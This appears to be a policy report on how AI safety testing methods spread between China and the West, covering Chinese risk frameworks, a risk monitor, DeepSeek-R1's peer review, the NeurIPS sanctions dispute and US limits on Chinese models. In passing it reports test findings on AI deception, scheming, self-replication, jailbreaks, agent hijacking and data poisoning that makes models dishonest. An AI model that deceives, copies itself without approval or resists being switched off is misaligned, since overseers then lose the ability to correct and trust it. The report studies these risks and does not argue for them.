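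Chinese research institutes use foreign testing tools more freely than Chinese companies do. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, used Inspect, a free toolkit from Britain's AI Security Institute. Inspect is useful for testing agents because it lets testers give a model files and tools, watch it work through a multi-step task, and keep a log that others can check. The laboratory used OpenCompass, a Chinese toolkit, for most of its question-and-answer tests.

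The laboratory's report introduces Inspect in its chapter on general ability, so its use there is evidence of shared software and only indirectly of shared ideas about danger. Shared software still makes later borrowing easier, because a team that already runs Inspect can add a British or American safety test with little extra work, and can share its own tests with British and American teams.

Much less has moved from China to the West. The clearest example of Western use is still BeaverTails, a Peking University dataset used in testing the American filter WildGuard. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents in English a frontier-risk benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which makes foreign use possible.

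Western safety researchers read Chinese frameworks. According to China Daily, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlighted Framework 2.0 and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, cites a framework by the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia. But Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, co-wrote the paper, so the citation isn't independent evidence that the framework has caught on abroad.

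### The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia's framework

The framework, which the two organisations first published in 2025, is the most developed Chinese system for deciding when a model has become too dangerous. Its "red lines" mark unacceptable outcomes, and its "yellow lines" give early warning. A model below both lines is in the green zone and needs only routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should add safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, the developer should stop developing or releasing it.

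Testers judge a model's risk by what it can do, who might cause harm with it, and the setting in which people use it, rather than by its score alone. A model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus is a bigger risk if anyone can run it unsupervised than if a company watches every request.

The Shanghai laboratory applied this method to its 18 models in July 2025, with Concordia running the biological and chemical tests, and no model crossed a red line.

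| Risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical | Yellow not ruled out for most |
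| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

These results are reassuring only about AI as it was in mid-2025, and it has advanced a great deal since. Even then, newer models scored worse than older ones on safety in cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the tests in February 2026 with eight Chinese and five American models. They expanded their cyberattack benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments. They found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when as little as 1 to 5 percent of its training examples were bad. Their training method reduced models' shifts in opinion under persuasion by up to 62 percent without making the models less capable.

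Liu and colleagues draw openly on foreign work. They refer to policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when they define frontier risks. They follow Google in separating AI that helps a human attacker from AI that carries out an attack alone, and they take their capture-the-flag tasks from CyBench, an American benchmark. They cite METR's finding that the length of tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months as a reason for updating the report.

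This is the best evidence so far that a testing standard moved from the United States to China. The laboratory adopted American tests that it could have replaced with its own, and used them again seven months later. The tests also found problems in Chinese models, so the laboratory wasn't choosing them for flattering results. It is still uncertain whether Chinese companies will delay a model because of a yellow or red result, since the laboratory can't force them to.

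### A Chinese developer joins in

In November 2026, staff at Z.ai and Concordia wrote rules for releasing open weights, as a companion to the second version of the Shanghai framework. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that developers who publish weights can't withdraw them, monitor their use or block dangerous users.

The framework recommends that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Before release, they should also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and test the result, to approximate the worst version someone else could make. The framework's preferred defence is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. But an attacker can still give a filtered model the missing information.

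A developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model. A yellow-zone model calls for a staged release or access for approved users, and a red-zone model should stay unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again. For example, Z.ai staged the release of its own GLM-5.3 and published the weights only after completing safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues draw on work from both countries. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities and TC260. They also thank Stephen Casper, who proposed in The Wire China, with Kristy Loke, that the two countries work together on open-model safety. Tse and colleagues discussed the subject at workshops in Paris and Shanghai. Concordia and FAR.AI, an American research group, hosted the Shanghai workshop. These links suggest that the ideas spread more through papers and meetings than through model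 hubs.

Z.ai's participation matters because the company releases some of the strongest open models. But only three of the eight contributors work there, and the framework doesn't commit the company to anything. The real test of whether Z.ai follows it will come when the company has a model that its rivals can't match and that its own evaluations put in the red zone.

The framework also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That is debatable, because a company running a model on its own servers could at least switch it off if it tried to act against its developer's wishes.

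### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia also tests other companies' models and publishes the results. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's English summary, describes tests for both dangerous abilities and safe behaviour. Most of the benchmarks came from the United States.

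| Benchmark | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 (from Meta) | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Capture-the-flag tasks | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
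| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 35 percent of models refused fewer than a fifth |
| StrongREJECT | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40 percent of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Only four models scored above 80 |

Concordia combined such results into a risk index for each domain. Over the year, the highest index of any model rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. Models that reason step by step were much more capable than other models but about as safe, so they made up most of the models with the worst combinations of high ability and weak safeguards.

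OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four domains and were the only families that always scored above 80 against jailbreaks. This supports CAISI's finding that the leading American models resist misuse better, and Concordia, unlike CAISI, is not part of the US Commerce Department. Still, the two sets of results aren't fully independent. American laboratories may have trained their models with American benchmarks in mind, and a Chinese model could look worse partly because its developers worried about different harms.

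The results don't divide neatly by country. The loss-of-control risk index for xAI's Grok rose sharply. The Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax showed early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk and then improved. They improved before Concordia published its first report, so its monitor can't have caused the change. The cause may have been competition, Chinese regulation or better refusal training.

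According to May 2026 headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. After the organisation launched a second version of the monitor in July, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may use different benchmarks, so the size of the rise is harder to interpret than its direction.

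### China's safety association and the international network

Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory can exchange methods with foreigners as research organisations, but governments mostly cooperate on testing through their AI safety institutes. The United States, Britain, Singapore, the European Union and six others formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024, without China. The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared three months later, at an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit.

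*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It describes the association as a coalition of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University, including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The association's leaders have credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

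The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it didn't test models itself when Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, but several of its members did. A foreign institute that wanted to compare results would therefore probably have to deal directly with the Shanghai laboratory or CAICT.

Singer and colleagues make a good case that the association is proof that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Chinese scientists had worried about AI safety since the late 2010s, and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain made the subject more respectable in Chinese policy circles. The first American and British institutes then served as examples to copy. Model hubs and shared benchmarks had no obvious role. The Chinese government's motives were probably mixed, but Singer and colleagues think it backed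 the association largely to gain a place in international discussions.

Chinese experts have other links to members of the network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Yao, Tse and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, on its steering committee, alongside Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the World Internet Conference, a Chinese organisation close to the internet regulator, has proposed going further, with shared evaluation tools and testing platforms that would give countries early warning of dangerous models. The proposal includes joint limits on AI in chemical, biological, nuclear and missile-related fields. These fields are sensible places to start because both countries already see such weapons as harmful, and neither would have to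 accept the other's political views. However, each government also has the most reason to keep its test questions secret in these fields.

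## Open papers, peer review and conferences

The Shanghai laboratory could borrow American safety tests, such as CyBench's hacking tasks, because their developers had published them. Publication can spread safety norms between the two countries in three ways. Preprints share methods, reviewers can set conditions for accepting a paper, and co-authors pick up each other's habits. Methods spread very well, but there is less evidence that peer review spreads norms, and joint work between the two countries has been declining since 2019.

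### What a paper can carry

A preprint is available to everyone at once. DeepSeek described R1 in a preprint in January 2025, the month it released the weights. The company had trained the model largely by rewarding correct answers instead of showing it worked examples chosen by people. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all research that year on this kind of training might owe something to R1. If she is right, a Chinese method spread through most of that field in about eight months. Methods have also spread from the West to China. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that Western researchers came up with the basic design of today's models and that Chinese companies have since changed other practices in the industry.

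Safety methods also spread through open papers, but the developers who adopt them may use them for different purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, notes that RLHF can teach a model to favour freedom and equality or to favour Communist Party ideology. A Chinese company can learn the technique from an American paper and write its own instructions for the raters.

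Journals and conferences have more leverage than preprint servers because they can reject papers. NeurIPS has an ethics review chair and requires authors to complete a checklist covering their work's limitations and possible harms. Under the NeurIPS handbook, authors who collude with reviewers lose every paper they have under consideration, and the organisers can inform their employers. The same rules apply to authors at Tsinghua and Stanford.

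Authors don't always obey such rules. In 2026 NeurIPS ran a detector of AI-written text on the 969 submissions to its position paper track, which people were supposed to write themselves. The detector found signs of AI writing throughout 273 of them (28 percent). Audits had put its false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, and it had flagged only 1 percent of the papers accepted that year by ICLR, another leading conference. A rule requiring weeks of safety testing would be even harder to enforce.

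Reviewers also have no power over people who don't need to publish. Academics need accepted papers to get jobs and grants, but a company that puts its model weights on Hugging Face can find millions of users without any reviewer's approval.

### The peer review of DeepSeek-R1

R1 is the best test of whether reviewers can make a Chinese company follow a safety norm, because it was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Nature, a British journal, published the paper on 17 September 2025. Two of the reviewers, Hugging Face engineer Lewis Tunstall and Arizona State University computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, have spoken about it publicly. Both work for American institutions.

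In response to reviewers' comments, DeepSeek's team explained more about the training data and the model's safety, and toned down language that made R1 sound human, according to Scientific American. The team also had to respond to press reports suggesting that OpenAI's researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A company can ignore such questions more easily when they come from journalists than when they come from reviewers whose approval it wants. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which AI had written. Tunstall said he couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't used OpenAI's examples, although other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested that DeepSeek hadn't needed them.

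The paper also contains safety results. DeepSeek tested R1 and its V3 base model with standard benchmarks and its own methods, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). The two models did slightly better than OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o on the standard tests but were vulnerable to jailbreaks. Developers rarely publish such unfavourable results about their own models on model cards. CAISI found the same weakness that month in R1-0528, a later version.

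It is less clear whether DeepSeek ran any of these tests because a reviewer asked for them. The added safety material could describe tests that the company had already done and left out of the preprint, in which case the reviewers changed only what DeepSeek publishes, not how it tests its models.

Nature's reviewers could have held back the paper on DeepSeek's R1, but their review came too late to affect the model, whose weights were already public. By the time the paper appeared, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face.

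Some scientists think that the reviewers let too much through. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which introduces a commentary in the journal Discover Artificial Intelligence, lists limited safety evaluations and an opaque account of the training data among its complaints. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Kambhampati said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others check and improve its methods. But he doubts that the reasoning R1 writes out before an answer shows how it reached that answer, because training rewarded everything that came before a correct result, including dead ends. His doubt matters to anyone who hopes to detect a dangerous model by reading its reasoning.

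Tunstall called the review "a very welcome precedent", and Sun wanted other companies to do the same. An American company that did so would be following a Chinese example, although Nature would set the conditions. DeepSeek met the reviewers' requests for one paper, but it doesn't seem to have become much more open about safety since then, judging by its failing grade and unanswered survey in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index.

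### Joint papers between the two countries

Researchers who work together can learn things that a finished paper leaves out, such as which tests a team ran first and when it decided to stop. An early example of joint work is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory Bill Gates set up in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a Chinese company that makes open models. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which greatly advanced deep learning. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues recount this history in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The history is about growing AI capabilities and includes little about safety.

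American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In AI safety, they found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common country for American researchers' foreign co-authors, and has kept that position. But a large majority of American safety research has no foreign co-author. A paper with British and Chinese co-authors counts once for each country, so the countries' percentages overlap. The data leave out 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete, so they don't cover the most recent tension between the two countries.

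Marina Zhang, an associate professor at the University of Technology Sydney, analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years in the Web of Science, a database of research papers. She told The Wire China that joint work between the United States and China on AI as a whole peaked in 2019, and that researchers worldwide are forming one cluster around China and another around the United States.

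These findings are compatible because two countries can remain each other's biggest partners while joint papers make up a smaller share of what they publish. China's own output has grown quickly. In 2025, authors based in China led 40 percent of the 40,000 articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society based in New York, double the 2020 level.

Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, described a bleaker situation to The Wire China than the counts suggest. He sees very few collaborations with China, if any, and said people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. Other scientists in the United States blame visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a programme from Donald Trump's first term that was meant to counter economic espionage but ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. A professor at a leading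 public university said applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities have become very hard to find.

The loss of students may matter more for safety norms than the loss of papers. A doctoral student spends years in a laboratory and takes its habits to the next job, while a co-author may only exchange drafts by email. Counts of joint papers miss much of this because they go by where authors work, so a paper by a Chinese student in California and an American professor is not counted.

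### The dispute over NeurIPS 2026

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). KrASIA reports that the 2025 conference accepted 5,290 papers and drew about 25,000 people. According to AI World, a tool that maps the industry, China overtook the United States that year in papers presented, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the top contributor.

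On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published a handbook for the next conference. For the first time, it explicitly tied submissions to compliance with American sanctions. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to the US Treasury sanctions office's search tool. The search tool covers much more than the restrictions NeurIPS has to follow.

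The number of institutions affected is uncertain. The Wire China counts dozens of Chinese organisations in the database, including large telecoms companies and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. Caixin also names Huawei, SenseTime, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC, and reports that no Chinese universities are on the list. Astralor, a Chinese news feed, gives a total of 873 barred organisations but doesn't break it down by country, so "dozens" is the safer figure for China. The rule also threatened collaborators of listed organisations, so a professor at an unlisted university could have lost a paper by co-writing it with someone at Huawei.

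The China Computer Federation, the professional society that helped found ModelScope, responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar request. Caixin reports that two researchers at Tencent declined senior roles at the conference. Some researchers elsewhere joined in. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers that year, although her employer was not on the list.

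On Friday 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of science and technology professionals, announced its own boycott. It accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend and said it would support trips to other conferences instead. The Standard reported that CAST also stopped counting NeurIPS papers as research output in its funding programmes, although it would still recognise their academic impact if a Chinese academic society had assessed them.

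NeurIPS reversed its decision the same day. The organisers apologised in a notice on the NeurIPS website, *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. They changed the link and said the policy matched those of earlier years and other conferences. According to The Wire China, they had meant to exclude only organisations on a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups. The handbook still notes that the foundation must obey American sanctions law.

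NeurIPS corrected its mistake in four days, but CAST still refused to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work. A Chinese scientist who had helped to oversee reviewing at earlier NeurIPS conferences told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit papers, for fear of looking politically incorrect at home. National scientific bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those conferences more competitive. Ren thinks that even organisations are at the mercy of governments, and the order of events supports him, since the damage outlasted the correction.

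There appears to be no public count yet of Chinese submissions or acceptances at the 2026 conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December. The best comparison is the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which met in Bremen in August. The China Computer Federation had downgraded IJCAI from A to B on the list that Chinese universities use in judging promotions. Chinese researchers still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60 percent of the total, and 541 were accepted, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. But a B grade is a milder deterrent than a boycott by several national bodies, and nobody risked looking disloyal by submitting to IJCAI.

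Some Chinese institutions are still involved in NeurIPS, and its organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that on 8 December Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, will be the first person working at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. He previously spent more than twenty years at Microsoft's research arm.

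Visa refusals can keep researchers away from a conference even without a boycott. At IJCAI, 669 people registered from China, the most of any country, but far fewer seemed to be there. An Bo, a senior organiser, told 雷峰网 that the German consulate in Guangzhou had refused many applicants. Authors who were refused visas could still publish, but they missed the conversations in which people compare how they actually work.

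Some of the critics wanted NeurIPS to move its foundation outside American jurisdiction. Holding the meeting in Sydney doesn't do that, because the foundation is in California. The legal risk also depends on how a norm is spread. In 2004 the US sanctions office dropped a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. According to Caixin, it then allowed ordinary peer review and copy-editing, but said that rewriting a sanctioned party's paper or co-writing one could still break the rules. Joint work therefore carries more legal risk than reviewing, although it probably teaches people more.

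### Whether safety research helps a rival

One objection to sharing safety research is that it may give a rival new abilities. RAND's analysts give several examples. RLHF can make a model obey whoever trains it. A test of how well a model carries out cyberattacks could also be used to train it to do them better. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, has a few times inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy the best American chips. RAND's analysts also worry that China would trust a safer system with more dangerous jobs, including military ones.

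Critics acknowledge that skilled Chinese researchers would discover most of these things anyway, but think that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress sped up. The Shanghai laboratory's use of CyBench fits their concern about cyber tests, since anyone can train a model on tasks that measure hacking, but CyBench was already public. The objection is much stronger against private joint projects, and against publishing some results, than against letting Chinese scientists attend a conference whose papers anyone can read. Publishing less would reduce the leak of frontier laboratories' research more than banning Chinese scientists from conferences.

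RAND's analysts would rather talk to China about non-technical topics:

- frameworks for managing risk, including "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a safeguard if its model reaches a certain ability
- "red lines" for dangerous abilities and behaviour
- incident reporting
- the experience of setting up and running a safety institute

The United States might learn from China about incident reporting. When the analysts wrote in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations in force required some form of it, while American officials were still discussing it. The analysts recommend starting early because they think experts who already know each other cooperate more easily later, as American and Soviet specialists did on nuclear safety.

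Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of technical work more closely. For each, they ask whether cooperation could advance dangerous abilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model | A hidden backdoor could let a country fake compliance | More suitable |
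| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments may bend standards to suit their own industries | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The same machines could train harmful models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of dangerous abilities | Methods for drawing out a model's full ability could improve a rival's models | Harder |

Verification is a good area for cooperation because it checks claims that someone has already made. A method for checking a developer's statement of how much computing power it used is unlikely to make anyone's models stronger. The checks could still reveal secrets, since an inspector in a data centre would see its security equipment. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find backdoors.

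Protocols are safe to share because they mostly describe what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because testers have to get the best performance out of a model to know what it can do. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" was at first just a simple instruction that raised scores, but developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into some models. A country that shared its best techniques of this kind would help its rival build better models.

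The ratings are relative, and Bucknall and colleagues don't want countries to avoid the two harder areas. Joint tests for bias or false statements would reveal little, and general testing software such as Inspect probably contains no secrets. The Shanghai laboratory had already used Inspect without any agreement between governments. The paper covers only risks, so a low-risk area might still bring few benefits.

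RAND's analysts and Bucknall's team agree on protocols but differ on verification, which is technical work that RAND would probably put off. Neither group has an example of AI safety cooperation that leaked something important. Some caution about their motives is reasonable, since two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND, and Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum, an American organisation that runs dialogues with Chinese scientists and so has an interest in finding subjects that are safe to discuss.

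### Unofficial dialogues between scientists

Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. Several on AI have continued under the second Trump administration, according to a student essay by Yaqi Li in China Focus. Li has worked at Fudan University's development institute and clearly favours the talks, but the essay gives dates and results that help readers judge them.

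The longest-running dialogue, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University, began in October 2019 and has had twelve rounds. Private foundations pay for it. Its most concrete product is a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, which the two institutions published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026. The glossary should help American and Chinese officials notice when they use the same word for different things, and neither country has to change its rules to use it.

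The Safe AI Forum's International Dialogues on AI Safety have met five times since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines for AI, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao both attended the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, which dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

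These talks may have influenced the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted the 2025 meeting. The framework it published with Concordia that year also uses red lines, and its tests cover self-replication and deception. The timing and the personal ties are consistent with that influence. Before founding Concordia, Brian Tse was an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. But the laboratory also cites American companies' policies, which set similar thresholds, so the talks were at most one of several sources. This looks like the strongest case of safety ideas reaching a Chinese laboratory through personal contact, much of it through Britain.

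Other results are mostly documents. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, had 88 signatories from 11 countries in 2025. Concordia and the Carnegie Endowment have jointly written about AI safety as a global public good. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars met at Fudan to compare how their countries regulate the most advanced models.

Li argues that this cooperation has intensified while relations between the governments have worsened. This is consistent with the fall in joint papers since 2019, because the dialogues involve a few dozen senior people and joint papers involve thousands of ordinary researchers. A small group of committed people can make a dialogue succeed, but graduate students can't learn how to test a model from it.

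The dialogues have less influence on governments. In the United States, philanthropists pay for most of them, while the people who advise Congress on AI tend to come from think tanks concerned with competition against China. Chinese participants are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes foreigners unsure whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or an official one. Li proposes official contacts between the dialogues and the standards bodies, NIST and TC260, because there is no established process for adding the glossary's definitions or the red lines to American or Chinese standards.

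## Government and company restrictions on the platforms

The NeurIPS sanctions rule discouraged Chinese researchers even after the organisers withdrew it. Governments and companies also restrict who can access a hub, who may use a model, how many new models are released and which researchers can meet. Only some of the most discussed measures were in force by early December 2026.

| Restriction | State in early December 2026 | Step it interrupts |
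|---|---|---|
| China's block on Hugging Face | In force, with ways around it | Reaching the platform |
| Removal of DeepSeek from US civilian agencies | In force | Reaching the models, for agencies and their suppliers |
| Wider US bans on government use of Chinese models | Proposed in Congress | Reaching the models |
| Public disclosure by US companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion | Keeping a model already in use |
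| Anthropic's measures against distillation | In force | Seeing how American models reason |
| US licences for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | In force | Seeing new Chinese models, by delaying them |
| Chinese limits on releasing top models abroad | Under discussion | Reaching the models |
| Chinese travel curbs on AI specialists | Reported by the press | Seeing how other laboratories work |

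### China's block on Hugging Face

Internet users in China lost direct access to Hugging Face in 2023, and Loke and Casper still described the site as banned in 2026. The authorities gave no public explanation, but the most likely reason is content control. China closely regulates the political output of AI services that run inside the country (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*), and Hugging Face lets visitors try models that no Chinese regulator has checked.

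Developers in China get around the block with mirrors, sites that serve Hugging Face's files from another address. The best known is HF-Mirror. After a programmer changes one setting, the usual Hugging Face tools download from the mirror.

A mirror that copies a model's whole repository also copies its card and licence, which are stored as files beside the weights. But software that loads a model by name usually fetches only the files needed to run it, so the user never receives the card. This happens on Hugging Face too, which means the block isn't the main reason a Chinese engineer might miss a warning. Users do have to visit the website to see some information, including other users' comments and Hugging Face's flags on suspicious files.

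Models with access conditions are harder to get in China. Meta, for example, asks people to accept Llama's terms on Hugging Face before downloading it, so a developer in China needs an account on a site that is blocked there. Developers upload their models to ModelScope separately, so whenever a model's card changes on Hugging Face, someone has to correct the ModelScope card too.

The block therefore makes the first step towards transfer inconvenient but does not prevent it. The large Chinese laboratories still publish on the site. Students and small companies probably lose more, because they have less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

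### American limits on government use

The strongest American measure now in force is a Department of Homeland Security order that requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July, although the government published it only on 20 October. The order is based on a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't apply to national security systems.

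Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*). Microsoft had already made R1 available to its cloud customers, a contrast that the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online drew in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Several American states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025.

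The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which Udinmwen describes as a major tracking problem. The wording would probably cover R1-1776, the derivative that Perplexity trained to drop DeepSeek's political limits. An agency could then have to remove an American product even though its maker had already dealt with one of the main American complaints about Chinese models.

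*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals in Congress that would go further. One is the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October. It would bar the whole federal government from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models, with limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Agencies would have to wait for detailed rules, due within 60 days of the bill becoming law.

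The other is section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill, which would apply to the Department of Defense. It names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). It also covers models whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a banned model, whether through further training, distillation, compression or merging.

Under that definition, the department would probably have to avoid the versions of R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, since DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers. It would also have to avoid AMD's compressed copies of giant Chinese models, although an American company published them. A supplier could no longer rely on the uploader's nationality and would need a record of every model used to make its own. The safety card that Chae and colleagues proposed would include that record.

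Zhou expects government restrictions to influence companies that sell to the government, since they may find it simpler to avoid Chinese models altogether than to keep two versions of a product. This seems likely for military contractors but less so for start-ups with no government customers, for which a cheap model matters more.

### The debate over a wider ban

The success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived talk of restricting Chinese models across the American economy. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites an Axios report that officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage companies from using the models without banning them. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also studied adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would in effect have required Americans to get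 a licence to use their technology.

American officials have three main worries. They think Beijing may want American companies to become dependent on its models, they accuse Chinese laboratories of copying American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who respond that Washington is afraid of losing its technological monopoly and that restrictions would expose the weaknesses of American AI. Some Americans also oppose restrictions, because Chinese models are cheap and nearly as good as American ones.

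There was no general ban by early December. Zhou found no Entity List action by October. In November, US officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

The same report describes a milder plan that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed. American companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing, but it wasn't clear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

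The plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen. Airbnb replied that it relies mostly on American models and uses a few Chinese ones only through approved American providers. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The Chinese embassy responded that making trade and technology political would "only stifle global AI advances".

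When a Chinese model runs on American servers, no customer data has to go to China, but Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that risks remain. CAISI's hijacking tests partly support him, because an American server doesn't protect an agent from hijacking. However, GLM-5.2 did far better in those tests than DeepSeek's R1-0528, so a rule based on each model's test results, unlike one based on nationality, would distinguish between the two.

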